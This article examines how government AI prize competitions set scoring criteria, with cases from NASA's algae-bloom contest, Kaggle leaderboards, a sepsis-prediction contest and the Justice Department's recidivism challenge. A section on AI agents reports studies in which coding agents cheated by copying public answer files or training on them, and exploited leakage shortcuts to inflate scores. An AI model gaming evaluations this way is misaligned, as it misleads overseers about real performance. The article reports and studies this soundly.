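# Prize competitions and hackathons for government AI: who sets the success criteria and what the tests miss

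## How a government competition turns a public task into a score

A challenge prize is a competition in which a sponsor announces a problem and pays for the best results, instead of hiring someone to work on it. Governments have used such prizes for centuries. In 1714, for example, Britain offered one for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea, and the winning entry was a clock. When the problem calls for artificial intelligence, the sponsor usually publishes a dataset and a rule for scoring predictions, and whoever scores best wins. Contestants therefore build whatever raises the score, and an agency may later buy a system because it came first.

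According to the *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026), the US General Services Administration's guide to running these contests, more than 100 federal agencies have run nearly 1,300 challenges since 2010 and offered over $250 million in prizes and other incentives. The dollar total is probably low. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already counted about $243 million across 814 competitions from 2010 to 2020. CSET's *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission* lists another 607 for 2020 to 2025, and just 44 of those offered $24.6 million. Even so, prizes are a tiny part of federal research spending, which came to over $1.3 trillion in the years to 2020.

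### One task, step by step

Lakes and reservoirs across the United States can fill with cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, and some of these blooms produce toxins that poison people and their pets. Water managers detect the toxins by taking samples, which is accurate but too slow and costly to do everywhere all the time. In December 2022 NASA opened a contest called Tick Tick Bloom, with $30,000 in prizes, to see whether satellite images could help. NASA wanted an algorithm that would help water managers decide where to sample and when to warn the public. DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, created the contest for NASA, and several other federal agencies collaborated, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

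The organisers could not rank entries by how well they inform a public health warning, so they had to replace that aim with a measure they could compute. *Cyanobacteria detection in small, inland water bodies with CyFi*, a paper about the software later developed from the contest, records most of the choices they made.

Most existing satellite tools for estimating cyanobacteria use images from Sentinel-3, whose 300-metre pixels pick out only about 5% of inland water bodies in the continental US. Sentinel-2 has pixels as small as 10 metres but lacks the colour bands that scientists normally use for these estimates. The organisers wanted to learn which data and methods would get around these limits. That is a sensible research question, but a water manager needs to know where to send the boat. Agency programme staff usually choose the problem. In GSA's list of team roles, a "subject matter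 anchor" from the relevant programme office typically sets both the goals and the criteria for winning.

The organisers chose the density of cyanobacteria cells in a water sample as the outcome to predict, which laboratories had already measured thousands of times. Density is an indirect measure of danger, since the toxin causes the harm, and some states base their warnings on toxin tests. The organisers then divided density into five severity levels, with boundaries at 20,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million cells per millilitre. They drew on guidelines from the EPA and the World Health Organization (WHO), but the WHO's scale has four levels and no boundary at 1 million. Agency scientists and outside experts tend to make these choices, often without the staff who issue the warnings. That mattered here because states act at different thresholds, so a fixed set of severity levels suited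 few of them. DrivenData learned this after the contest, when it interviewed water and health experts from six states.

The data came from 14 organisations that had collected 23,570 samples for their own purposes. Wetstone reported in *Meet the winners of the Tick Tick Bloom* that North Carolina supplied over 10,000 of them and California over 5,000, while most states had fewer than 500. Organisations in California run their analysis only when they suspect a bloom, so their samples are heavily skewed towards severe cases. The organisations that had kept records in effect defined the task, which left out lakes that nobody sampled and the people who swim in them.

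Then came the metric, the formula that turns a model's predictions into one number. The organisers used root mean squared error, which they worked out separately for each of four regions and then averaged:

Error in a region = √( sum of (predicted level − true level)² ÷ number of samples in the region )

Score = (Midwest error + Northeast error + South error + West error) ÷ 4

A lower score is better. Wetstone explained that averaging by region gave contestants a reason to do well across the whole country, not only where there were the most samples. This helps, although North Carolina presumably still dominates the South's score and California the West's.

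Because the metric squares errors, one large miss can count as much as several small ones. In a region with four samples, a model that gets three right and misses the fourth by two levels has an error of 1, and so does a model that misses all four by one level. The metric also penalizes a false alarm as much as underestimating a bloom by the same margin, which a public health official might well dispute. It penalizes confusing levels 1 and 2, where a warning may depend on the answer, as much as confusing levels 3 and 4, which both fall inside the WHO's "high" band. These trade-offs come with root mean squared error, which is a standard choice, so nobody need have intended them.

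Data scientists, often at the platform company, usually write the scoring formula. GSA suggests adding data scientists to the team for this purpose and advises them to make sure the formula supports the desired kind of innovation. DrivenData has written that understanding how users work is crucial to deciding which performance metrics are most relevant, but the interviews that gave it that understanding took place after scoring had ended.

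To test the entries, the organisers gave contestants 17,060 samples with the answers attached and kept the answers to 6,510 others secret. Held-out data like this shows whether a model has learned general patterns or only memorised its examples. Neighbouring lakes often bloom together, however, so a model could partly infer a test lake's answer from a training lake nearby, which is a form of data leakage. DrivenData therefore grouped the samples into geographical clusters and randomly assigned each whole cluster to either the training set or the test set. No test sample lay within 15 kilometres of a training sample.

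The fifteen-kilometre separation was a good precaution, but it could not stop models from exploiting patterns that ran across a whole state. All the winning models used longitude, which worked partly as a clue to which organisation had taken the sample. A model could do well by predicting severe blooms everywhere in California.

While a contest is running, the platform normally scores each set of predictions that contestants upload and updates a public leaderboard. The final ranking, or private leaderboard, uses separate data on which contestants have had no feedback. In a contest hosted by CodaLab, another platform, in early 2024, entrants could see their scores for six weeks, then handed over their models for the organisers to run on a private test set. GSA also describes testing the top solutions on separate data as the usual practice. Contests have this second ranking because every visible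 score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and with enough attempts a contestant can make gains that vanish on fresh data. Raphael Kiminya, who came third in Tick Tick Bloom, told DrivenData that temperature and humidity were the only weather variables that had improved results on both the local validation data and the test set. DrivenData's rules allow each person only one account, which limits the number of attempts. The platform usually handles all this automatically, and front-line staff would have little reason to know that it matters.

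Scores had largely determined the winners by the time of the award. More than 1,300 people joined, and 115 teams made over 900 submissions. The best submission had an error of 0.76, less than half that of a simple benchmark model. The top three received $13,000, $9,000 and $8,000, including bonuses for the best written explanations. Only the five highest scorers could compete for the bonuses, so a team's explanation counted only if its predictions on the hidden samples were among the most accurate.

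The contest succeeded as research. It showed that Sentinel-2 images contain enough information for the job, and that fairly simple models based on decision trees could extract it. Turning this into a usable tool took much more work. DrivenData tried over 30 configurations, dropped longitude, and switched from severity levels to an estimate of density so that each state could apply its own threshold. It also removed samples more than 550 metres from any mapped water, after several winners pointed out that some samples seemed to be on dry land. The CyFi paper attributes these to "a small amount of noise", but the filter removed about a third of the training samples and a quarter of the hidden samples used to rank the entries.

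The finished tool, CyFi, beat a leading Sentinel-3 method on the lakes both could cover (72% accuracy against 66%), and over half of its test points were in places the Sentinel-3 method classed as land. On 231 new samples from California in summer 2023, CyFi ranked the advisory levels correctly but greatly overestimated the cell counts. Where there was no bloom, its median estimate was 92,560 cells per millilitre, when the true figure should have been under 20,000. The developers attribute this to the skew in California's samples, and they recommend CyFi for deciding where to sample, not as a replacement for sampling.

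### Whom the guides say to consult

It would be unfair to say that official advice ignores users. GSA tells agencies to involve the intended "customer" early in the design, so as to learn what might stop people from adopting the result, and to meet end users to agree on both the problem statement and the measures. It recommends asking who will use a solution and what features it must have. It also suggests inviting public comment on draft rules, or running a small pilot contest first. Had NASA's organisers put the threshold question to the six states beforehand, they would probably have learned in a few conversations what they learned a year later. (State agencies were not strangers to the project; the CyFi paper thanks several among its advisers and suppliers of data.)

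In GSA's toolkit, the programme office and its subject experts define the criteria for winning, and the customer advises. People who will be affected by a system but won't use it have no role of their own in the toolkit's list. They might be included as stakeholders or as people who know the problem well, but a team could follow the list faithfully without speaking to any of them. GSA also tells staff to ask their lawyers how the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Federal Advisory Committee Act limit the ways they can consult the public.

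GSA gives sound and fairly specific advice on judges. Agencies should choose people with a range of expertise, because one social scientist on a panel with five engineers will probably notice something the engineers miss. Each submission should get at least three independent evaluations. Judges should disclose conflicts of interest, train on a common protocol, and help develop the criteria from early on. The last point matters most for AI contests, because when a formula ranks the entries, a varied panel's only real chance to influence the result is while someone is still writing the formula.

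Judges do not always make the final decision. Under the main US prize law, the head of an agency appoints judges to select the winners, but some other legal authorities leave the final choice to an official. In Britain, Challenge Works' published terms for a smart data prize let the Department for Business and Trade depart from the judges' recommendations at its sole discretion. Sponsors also have wide freedom over the criteria. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Scoring Guides* for a US government AI challenge for young people allot up to 15 points for identifying a real community problem and up to 10 for relevance to the "priorities, values, or vision" of the President and his administration.

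Challenge Works, a British organisation that has run over 100 prizes since 2012, gives similar advice to GSA but goes further on users. It also sells its services to sponsors, so its guide is partly an advertisement. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026) recommends consulting end users, future judges and potential entrants during the design, and argues that asking entrants is essential and not a conflict of interest. Its best example is a $1 million prize for devices to help people with lower-limb paralysis. Before the launch, researchers interviewed, visited and surveyed users of assistive technology, and their findings shaped the judging criteria. To win, finalists had to show that people with paralysis had taken a real part in designing and testing their devices, whereas in GSA's toolkit, consultation is only advice to organisers. Andrew Slorance, a wheelchair user, won with a lightweight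 smart wheelchair. It is less clear that this approach would suit a contest about predicting numbers, because an entrant on a data platform may never meet a user.

### Why nobody can add a criterion later

GSA requires agencies to state all their judging criteria in the competition announcement, and they "cannot use any criteria not included" there. Challenge Works similarly advises organizers to set the criteria during design and stick to them.

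The case for the rule is strong. Entrants pay for their own work and most win nothing, so they need to know the terms before they decide whether to take part. A sponsor that could add criteria after seeing the entries could steer the prize to a favourite, or appear to. Losers also sometimes sue. After the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran a contest to stop automated phone calls, an unsuccessful entrant challenged the decision at the Government Accountability Office and then in the US Court of Federal Claims. The FTC won, and GSA cites the case as a reason to write down a protocol and follow it.

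But the rule protects bad criteria as well as good ones. If NASA's organisers had noticed the longitude shortcut in January 2023, halfway through the competition, they could have marked down the models that used it only by applying an unannounced criterion to people who had spent weeks working under the published one. The fair course was to pay the winners and fix the problem afterwards, which is roughly what happened.

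The timetable makes such mistakes more likely. GSA estimates that an algorithm contest takes three to six months in all, including one to three months to prepare the data and scoring system. The contest itself usually lasts one to three weeks, though Tick Tick Bloom stayed open for nine. The criteria therefore become final just before hundreds of skilled competitors start examining the data. They are the people most likely to find the faults, as the winners did with the samples on dry land, but by then it is too late to change the criteria. A pilot contest would bring some of that scrutiny forward, as would splitting a contest into phases with their own criteria, which GSA also recommends considering.

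Sponsors can also announce a broader set of criteria at the start. In a contest to estimate the water held in mountain snow, which DrivenData hosted for the US Bureau of Reclamation, entrants had to report whether the features their models relied on made scientific sense. A panel of judges assesses entries for Britain's Manchester Prize for AI, and its *Eligibility & Judging Criteria* ask teams to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions their systems would save. Criteria like these cover more of what a public body cares about, but they depend on judgement and, in the British case, on the entrants' own forecasts. They may also put off contestants who prefer a formula because it leaves no room for argument. Andrew Wheeler, who came second in Tick Tick Bloom, has said he is more hesitant about contests with "soft assessment" after spending a lot of time on one and winning nothing.

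### Prizes, hackathons and tenders

Instead of a prize competition, a government can hold a hackathon or issue an ordinary tender. A hackathon is a short event, usually one to three days, in which teams build prototypes and judges rank them. In a tender, the government describes what it wants to buy, companies submit proposals, and officials choose one. The three differ mainly in what the government pays for and when the requirements become final.

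| | What the government pays for | When the requirements become final |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge prize | Results, after the work is done | When the sponsor publishes the rules |
| Hackathon | A quick prototype, often for a small prize or none | Partly during the event, as teams interpret a broad theme |
| Ordinary tender | Future work or a product, under a contract | In the tender documents, and then in the contract |

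Competitions have several advantages over tenders. GSA says that contracts and grants go to proposals for future work, which pushes agencies towards suppliers with a track record, whereas a prize lets an agency set a target without guessing who will reach it. If nobody succeeds, the government keeps most of its money. The algae contest also supports the claim that competitions attract new people. Its three winners were a bioinformatics engineer from China, an American data scientist with a doctorate in criminal justice, and a freelancer from Kenya, none of whom would have been an obvious bidder for a NASA contract on water quality. CSET adds that a contest lets an agency see how competing systems perform before it commits to buying one. This is very useful in a field where sales demonstrations can mislead, provided that the contest data resemble the conditions of use.

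Contests save the government money partly by shifting costs to the entrants. At least 112 of the 115 teams in Tick Tick Bloom worked for nothing, and GSA concedes that prizes often limit participation to those who can afford to lose. It also warns that running a contest can cost as much as the prizes and isn't always faster than awarding a grant.

A tender can cover things that a score leaves out. The Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on procurement, tells buyers of AI to plan for maintenance and staff training, and to include procedures for handling incidents and reversing faulty updates in the contract. Its *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* also warns that "accuracy" can hide a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and that buyers should discuss the practical and legal effects of each kind of error with experts. Tick Tick Bloom's formula included none of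 this. The winning models faced few limits on size or running cost, and they had to work only once, on clean data prepared by someone else. An agency that wants to buy the winning model therefore has to consider the purchase before it writes the competition rules, and GSA advises involving the contracting office and lawyers at that stage.

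## Do competition leaderboards mislead? Evidence from Kaggle and a sepsis contest

An agency that buys the winner of a contest is counting on the system to work about as well in use as it did in the test. The winning score can be too high for three reasons. The winner may have been lucky with the cases the organisers held back. Contestants may have submitted repeatedly until their entries fitted the public leaderboard's hidden answers (leaderboard overfitting). Or the data in use may differ from the contest's data (distribution shift). On the evidence so far, distribution shift does much more damage than overfitting, although critics of leaderboards tend to worry most about overfitting.

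### Luck in picking a winner

Suppose that 100 teams enter a contest and all their systems are equally good. Each would be right 80% of the time over an unlimited number of cases, but the organisers have only 1,000 cases to score them on. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in one team's score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Any one team will probably score between 77.5% and 82.5%. But the organisers pick the highest of 100 scores, which will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true figure if the teams make their errors independently. The winner therefore scores about 83%, although it is no better than the team that came last. On 1,000 fresh cases it would most likely score around 80%.

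More entries make this worse, but only slowly. With 10,000 equally good entries, the top score would be about 85%. More test cases help a good deal. If the organisers scored the original 100 entries on 10,000 cases, the winner would score about 81%.

Real contestants tend to fail on the same cases because they train on the same data with much the same software. A hard batch of cases therefore lowers everyone's score without moving anyone up the ranking. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong about the same photograph 85% of the time, against 62% if their errors had been independent. The same degree of similarity would cut the winner's lucky margin in the example from about 3 points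 to about 2.

Similarity also makes the top entries hard to tell apart. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) reanalyzed a contest on Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine learning competitions, in which 200 teams had tried to predict the quality of photographs. They compared the public leaderboard's top ten submissions on the 8,400 cases reserved for the final ranking. After allowing for the number of comparisons, they could distinguish the leader only from the submissions in eighth and ninth place. A sponsor has to give first prize to somebody, but an agency deciding what to buy would do better to treat the first several entries as tied and choose among them on cost or ease of use.

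### How feedback gives away the answers

Luck needs only one submission per team. Leaderboard overfitting needs many, because it works by extracting the hidden answers from the scores.

In a hypothetical contest with yes-or-no answers, a public leaderboard scores entries on 4,000 hidden cases. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 files of random guesses. By chance, about half of them score slightly over 50%. The contestant keeps those files and takes their majority vote on each case. Their slight agreements with the hidden answers add up, while their random mistakes largely cancel out. The combined file would score about 55% on the leaderboard but still only 50% on any other cases.

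Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 4,000 leaderboard cases and 8,000 others to check the result. They proved that the error it can create grows in proportion to √(k ÷ n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of leaderboard cases. Few contestants would do this on purpose, but they do something similar if they keep every small change that raises the public score and drop every change that lowers it.

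Their remedy, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the same contestant's previous best and shows the new score only if it is better by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. In the version designed for real contests, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, so it adjusts to the data. The random guesser soon gets stuck, because each lucky success raises the score to beat and makes another success less likely. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of (log k ÷ n). If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard increases tenfold, while the limit on the Ladder's error increases by about a quarter.

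The Ladder gives honest contestants no feedback on small but genuine improvements. It also assumes that each contestant has only one account, because anyone with several can start afresh with each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that, under the Ladder, the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. DrivenData's rule of one account per person is therefore useful.

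When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from the photograph contest through the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed. This meant that the Ladder had done no harm, but also that there had been very little overfitting to prevent.

### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

The photograph contest was typical. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for leaderboard overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Between them, the contests used five kinds of metric.

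Kaggle's format makes a good natural experiment for detecting overfitting. The platform normally splits the hidden cases at random between the public and private leaderboards, so distribution shift can't explain a gap between them. If contestants were overfitting, their public scores would keep rising while their private scores stalled.

Overfitting to the public leaderboard was rare. In 34 contests scored on simple accuracy, public and private scores rose together in all but one. The average gap in most contests was under 2 percentage points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one, as chance would predict. The busiest contest drew 35,247 submissions and showed no large effect. Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting ought to be worst. In the four busiest contests they found gaps of about 1 point at most, and in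 one of those contests the private scores were better than the public ones.

Five of the 34 accuracy contests did have larger gaps, and all five had something wrong with their test data. In one, the organisers had not split the cases at random. Three had only 90, 100 or 209 cases in one of the two parts. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from just seven people. Public agencies could easily make this last mistake, since their records often include many rows from the same school, hospital or lake. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test cases, which is more than Tick Tick Bloom's hidden set had.

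In the largest study of whether competition leaderboards mislead, a better public score nearly always went with a better score on new cases of the same kind, even after tens of thousands of attempts. This is evidence against the common belief that contestants tune their entries to the leaderboard until the scores mean nothing.

One plausible explanation is that the entries are similar to each other. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 test images are enough to score about 257,000 typical classifiers with a 95% chance that every score is within 1 point of the truth, and that allowing for similarity roughly quadruples the number of classifiers. The calculation assumes that nobody designs the classifiers in response to the scores. Blum and Hardt point out another plausible explanation, which is that contestants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their old one are in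 effect applying the Ladder to their own submissions.

Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. That seems too strong, because Kaggle already restricted how often people could submit, so its contests don't show what would happen without the limit. Using their most sensitive statistical test, they also found more small gaps than chance would produce, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. Nearly all the large gaps were in contests set for classes, which may get less checking than Kaggle's main contests with prize money. A small agency's first attempt might resemble a class contest more than a main one. Still, leaderboard overfitting is a fairly small risk for an organiser with a large, randomly divided test set and a separate final ranking.

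However, a random split only tests a system on more data from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be the more pressing problem, and a medical contest held the same year supports this.

### The sepsis contest and the third hospital

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, and delays in treatment appear to raise the risk of death. In 2019 the medical data archive PhysioNet and the Computing in Cardiology conference ran a contest to predict sepsis from the records of intensive care patients. The contest was academic, but US government research agencies helped fund it. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, describe how they designed it and what went wrong.

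For every hour of every patient's stay, an entry had to raise an alarm or stay silent. The organisers, who included doctors, thought that standard metrics would miss the value of an early warning, so they wrote their own:

- If a patient developed sepsis, an alarm earned credit from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after it, with the most credit at 6 hours before. An alarm more than 12 hours ahead cost a little.
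- If a patient developed sepsis and the system was silent, the penalty began 6 hours before onset and grew from there.
- If a patient never developed sepsis, each hour of alarm cost a little, because false alarms waste staff time and erode trust. Silence earned and cost nothing.

They added up the points over all hours and patients, then rescaled the total:

Score = (entry's total − total for constant silence) ÷ (best possible total − total for constant silence)

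A perfect system scores 1. A system that never raises an alarm scores 0, and one that scores below 0 is worse than having no system. This metric is much better thought out than the squared error in Tick Tick Bloom, because it treats missed cases and false alarms differently and accounts for when a warning is useful.

The organisers published the records of 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (A) and Emory University Hospital (B). For the test they held back other patients from A and B, and patients from a third, unnamed system (C) that had supplied no training data. To guard against leaderboard overfitting, they allowed each team ten scored submissions in the official phase, gave feedback only on patients from A, and ran each team's chosen entry on the full hidden data once. According to PhysioNet's final ranking, they disqualified five teams for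 submitting code very similar to another team's, which would have been a way to get more than ten tries.

Of 104 teams, 88 produced an entry that ran successfully on the full test. The official top five scored as follows:

| Rank | All patients | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
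| 4 | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5 | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |

At hospital C, all five did worse than a system that never raised an alarm.

Leaderboard overfitting can't account for this. Contestants had feedback on patients from A and none on the hidden patients from B, yet the winner's scores at the two hospitals were almost identical. There was some ordinary overfitting to the training records, on which the winner scored 0.54 and 0.52 (Reyna and Clifford, 2020, *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*). The hidden patients from A and B revealed that overfitting, but only the third hospital revealed the larger problem. Across all the entries, the ranking at A was closely correlated with the ranking at B (0.95) but had essentially no relation to the ranking at C (−0.03).

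Reyna and colleagues say that entries tended to fail at C if they had learned how one hospital collected data. The contest dated the onset of sepsis partly by when staff took blood cultures and gave antibiotics. A model could therefore score better by learning what staff at A and B tend to do when they suspect an infection, but that clue may be useless in a hospital with other routines. Longitude was a similar clue in Tick Tick Bloom.

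The failure may have come partly from where the entries set their alarm thresholds. The organisers also computed AUROC, a standard metric of how well a system ranks cases from low to high risk, regardless of its alarm threshold. On that metric, the entries that did best at A and B also tended to do best at C (correlations of about 0.94). So some of the ability to rank patients by risk probably carried over, and a hospital might recover part of the benefit by resetting the threshold using data from its own patients. CyFi's overestimates in California were a similar fault.

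How the organisers combined the hospitals' results also mattered. The final score pooled all the patients, so the losses at hospital C lowered the winner's result only from about 0.43 to 0.36. If the organisers had given each hospital equal weight, as NASA's contest did with regions, the runner-up would have overtaken the winner. If they had required a score above zero at every hospital, none of the top five would have qualified. The team CIS2216 scored 0.193 at hospital C but came 55th overall because it did poorly at A and B.

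Reyna and Clifford raise a fair objection to reading too much into the results from hospital C. The organisers had matched the three hospitals' data one variable at a time, but combinations of variables may still have differed so much that no algorithm trained at A and B could have performed well at C. In that case the contestants would not be at fault, but a hospital thinking of buying the winning system would still have no way of knowing whether it resembled A or C until it tried the system on its own patients. Damage-mapping models have the same problem when a new disaster looks unlike earlier ones.

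Reyna and Clifford also tried combining 70 of the algorithms in a vote. At hospital C they raised an alarm only if all but one of the selected models agreed. The vote did only modestly better than the individual entries because the models had mostly failed at C in the same way. Similarity between entries reduces the role of luck in the winner's score, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the entries have learned.

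### Private testing and AI agents

The Kaggle and sepsis evidence dates from 2019 and earlier, when people wrote most of their entries by hand. Since then, leaderboards have become important in marketing AI models, and AI agents have begun to do the contestants' work.

The best-known leaderboard for chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. This is winner's luck again, except that here one company holds all the tickets. To show the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between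 them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a gap like that is unremarkable, but a company free to choose would have published the higher one. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies concerned, and they disclose this.)

Singh and colleagues also found signs of overfitting. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test closely resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. They recommend that the site bar companies from withdrawing scores and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three. Most government contests already have similar rules. The sepsis contest, for example, let each team nominate only one entry before anyone knew the final scores.

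A newer concern is that AI agents may cheat to raise their public scores. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave 13 coding agents 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle contests. Each agent had training data and a public evaluation file that included the answers, while the researchers kept a private set hidden. A simulated user then repeatedly asked for a better public score. The agent cheated in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying the public answers into its predictions or by training on them. In a smaller preliminary experiment, two leading models cheated in all ten runs. Their public accuracy reached 100%, but their accuracy on the hidden cases stayed near 81%. More capable agents cheated more often, and heavier pressure from the user made agents start cheating sooner.

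A normal contest's private leaderboard would catch this kind of cheating because its answers stay hidden. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on Kaggle-style tasks, draws the same distinction. Agents broke rules about which data they could use, but none saw the held-out cases. The entrant is the person most likely to be fooled, because they see a perfect score on a laptop and submit a mediocre model. An agency that has an agent build a model in-house instead of running a contest could be fooled in the same way, and it would have no private leaderboard score to reveal the problem.

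Flaws in the contest data are harder to guard against. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and asked judges whether each agent's final solution relied on them. The answer was yes in 57.1% of verdicts overall, and in 82.5% for a task in which the same entities appeared in both the training and test data. DrivenData's 15-kilometre separation was meant to prevent this form of leakage. If a real contest has such a flaw throughout its hidden data, the shortcut will raise the private score as well as the public one, and entries that use it will rank higher in the final standings.

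Telling agents not to cheat has had mixed results. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an explicit instruction against exploiting the public answers cut cheating from 100% of runs to 8.3%. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt asking agents to pay attention to the validity of their results lowered the rate by only about 6 points. A ban on one named file is easy to obey, but to avoid leakage in general, an agent has to notice the leak and then give up the higher score. Organisers should probably not rely on instructions to prevent leakage in general.

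Sometimes the answers to a test are available to those taking it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of two coding models, states that all four of the agent benchmarks they used were open to cheating, either because the test files still held old versions of the code containing the solution or because an agent could find the solution on the web. The report also cites evidence of such cheating in public leaderboard results. A government contest built on already published records has the same weakness.

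Organisers can't easily spot all this by reading the entries. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), an economic analysis of AI-assisted work, argues that prizes for performance on a fixed dataset reward trial and error, and that reviewing thousands of submissions by hand to separate it from real innovation costs too much. Agents make each trial cheaper. The sepsis contest was fairly well protected against agents copying or looking up answers, because contestants submitted their code and never received the hidden patients' records. An agent could still have learned the habits of hospitals A and B, as the human contestants did, and only the test on patients from hospital C would have revealed this.

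## Predicting re-arrest: the US Justice Department's 2021 contest

In 2021 the US Justice Department ran a contest in which a system could win a prize for fairness without ever predicting that anyone would be re-arrested. At least three teams won prizes that way. The sepsis contest, by contrast, gave a score of zero to a system that never raised an alarm.

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the department's research agency, wanted better forecasts of who would be arrested again after leaving prison on parole. Parole departments use such forecasts to decide how closely to supervise people and whom to offer extra help. NIJ staff explain in the *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Webinar Transcript* (2021) that existing tools tend to predict risk better for white men than for other groups. They hoped the contest would also improve accuracy for women and Black parolees.

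### The task and the two scores

*Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a critique from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), puts the prize money at $723,000. Georgia's parole department supplied the records of 25,835 people who left the state's prisons between 2013 and 2015. The records covered each person's age, sex, race, criminal history, time in prison and conditions of parole. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) gave contestants the outcomes for about 18,000 people and withheld those for the other 7,807. It had removed everyone whom Georgia did not list as Black or white, because they were so few that someone might have identified them. The contest therefore couldn't test whether a model was fair to Hispanic or Asian parolees.

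The contest ran in three rounds between the end of April and the end of June. In the first, contestants estimated each person's probability of being arrested for a new felony or misdemeanour within a year of release. NIJ then removed the people who had been arrested, added information about drug tests and jobs on parole, and asked for forecasts for the second year. The third round repeated this for the third year. Each team could submit only once per round, so teams could not overfit to a leaderboard by guessing repeatedly. But the last of these arrests dated from 2018, so the contest was not a prospective test, in which contestants commit to predictions before the events happen.

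For accuracy, NIJ used the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts:

Brier score = sum of (forecast − outcome)² ÷ number of people

The outcome is 1 if police arrested the person and 0 if they did not. A forecast of 0.3 adds 0.49 to the sum if there was an arrest and 0.09 if there was not. A lower score is better, and a forecast of 0.5 for everyone scores 0.25. The Brier score is a sensible choice because contestants do best on average by giving the probability they believe.

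The second score was NIJ's own invention:

Fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap in false positive rates)

To calculate the gap, NIJ treated anyone with a forecast of 0.5 or more as flagged for re-arrest. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who were flagged. The gap is the absolute difference between the rates for Black and white parolees. NIJ calculated the fairness score separately for men and women, and a higher score is better.

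*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) explains why NIJ concentrated on false positives. People wrongly labelled high-risk may get excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes for them and which leaves less time for parolees who need help. If Black parolees are wrongly labelled more often, they bear more of that harm. The concern is reasonable, but there was a problem with how NIJ turned it into a formula.

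### Why flagging nobody could win

Mohler and Porter (2021, *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*) tested several methods using data on the 18,028 people whose outcomes were public, with about half for training and the rest for testing. Of the full group, 5,377 were arrested again in the first year, a base rate of 0.298. The table gives some of the results from Porter and Mohler (2022, *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*). The last row is calculated from the base rate.

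| Method | Brier score | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.192 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0.787 |
| Linear regression | 0.192 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.793 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.192 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.796 |
| Linear regression, capped just below 0.5 | 0.192 | 0 | 0 | 0.808 |
| Forecast of 0.298 for everyone | 0.209 | 0 | 0 | 0.791 |

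The ordinary linear regression has a gap of 1.8 percentage points, so its fairness score is (1 − 0.192) × (1 − 0.018), or 0.793. If every forecast of 0.5 or higher is lowered to 0.4999, the model flags nobody. There are then no false positives in either group, so the gap is zero and the fairness score rises to 0.808. This was the best result of any method tested, and the Brier scores of all the methods ranged only from 0.192 to 0.193.

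The cap barely reduces accuracy. Suppose a model gives some people a 60% chance of arrest, and 60% of them are arrested. Lowering their forecasts to 0.4999 raises their average squared error by about (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01. If one parolee in 20 had such a forecast, the overall Brier score would rise by 0.0005. Few people had forecasts that high, since the base rate was so far below the threshold.

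Without the cap, the linear regression would have needed a Brier score of about 0.177 to match the capped version. Gradient boosting, a much more flexible method, did not improve on 0.192.

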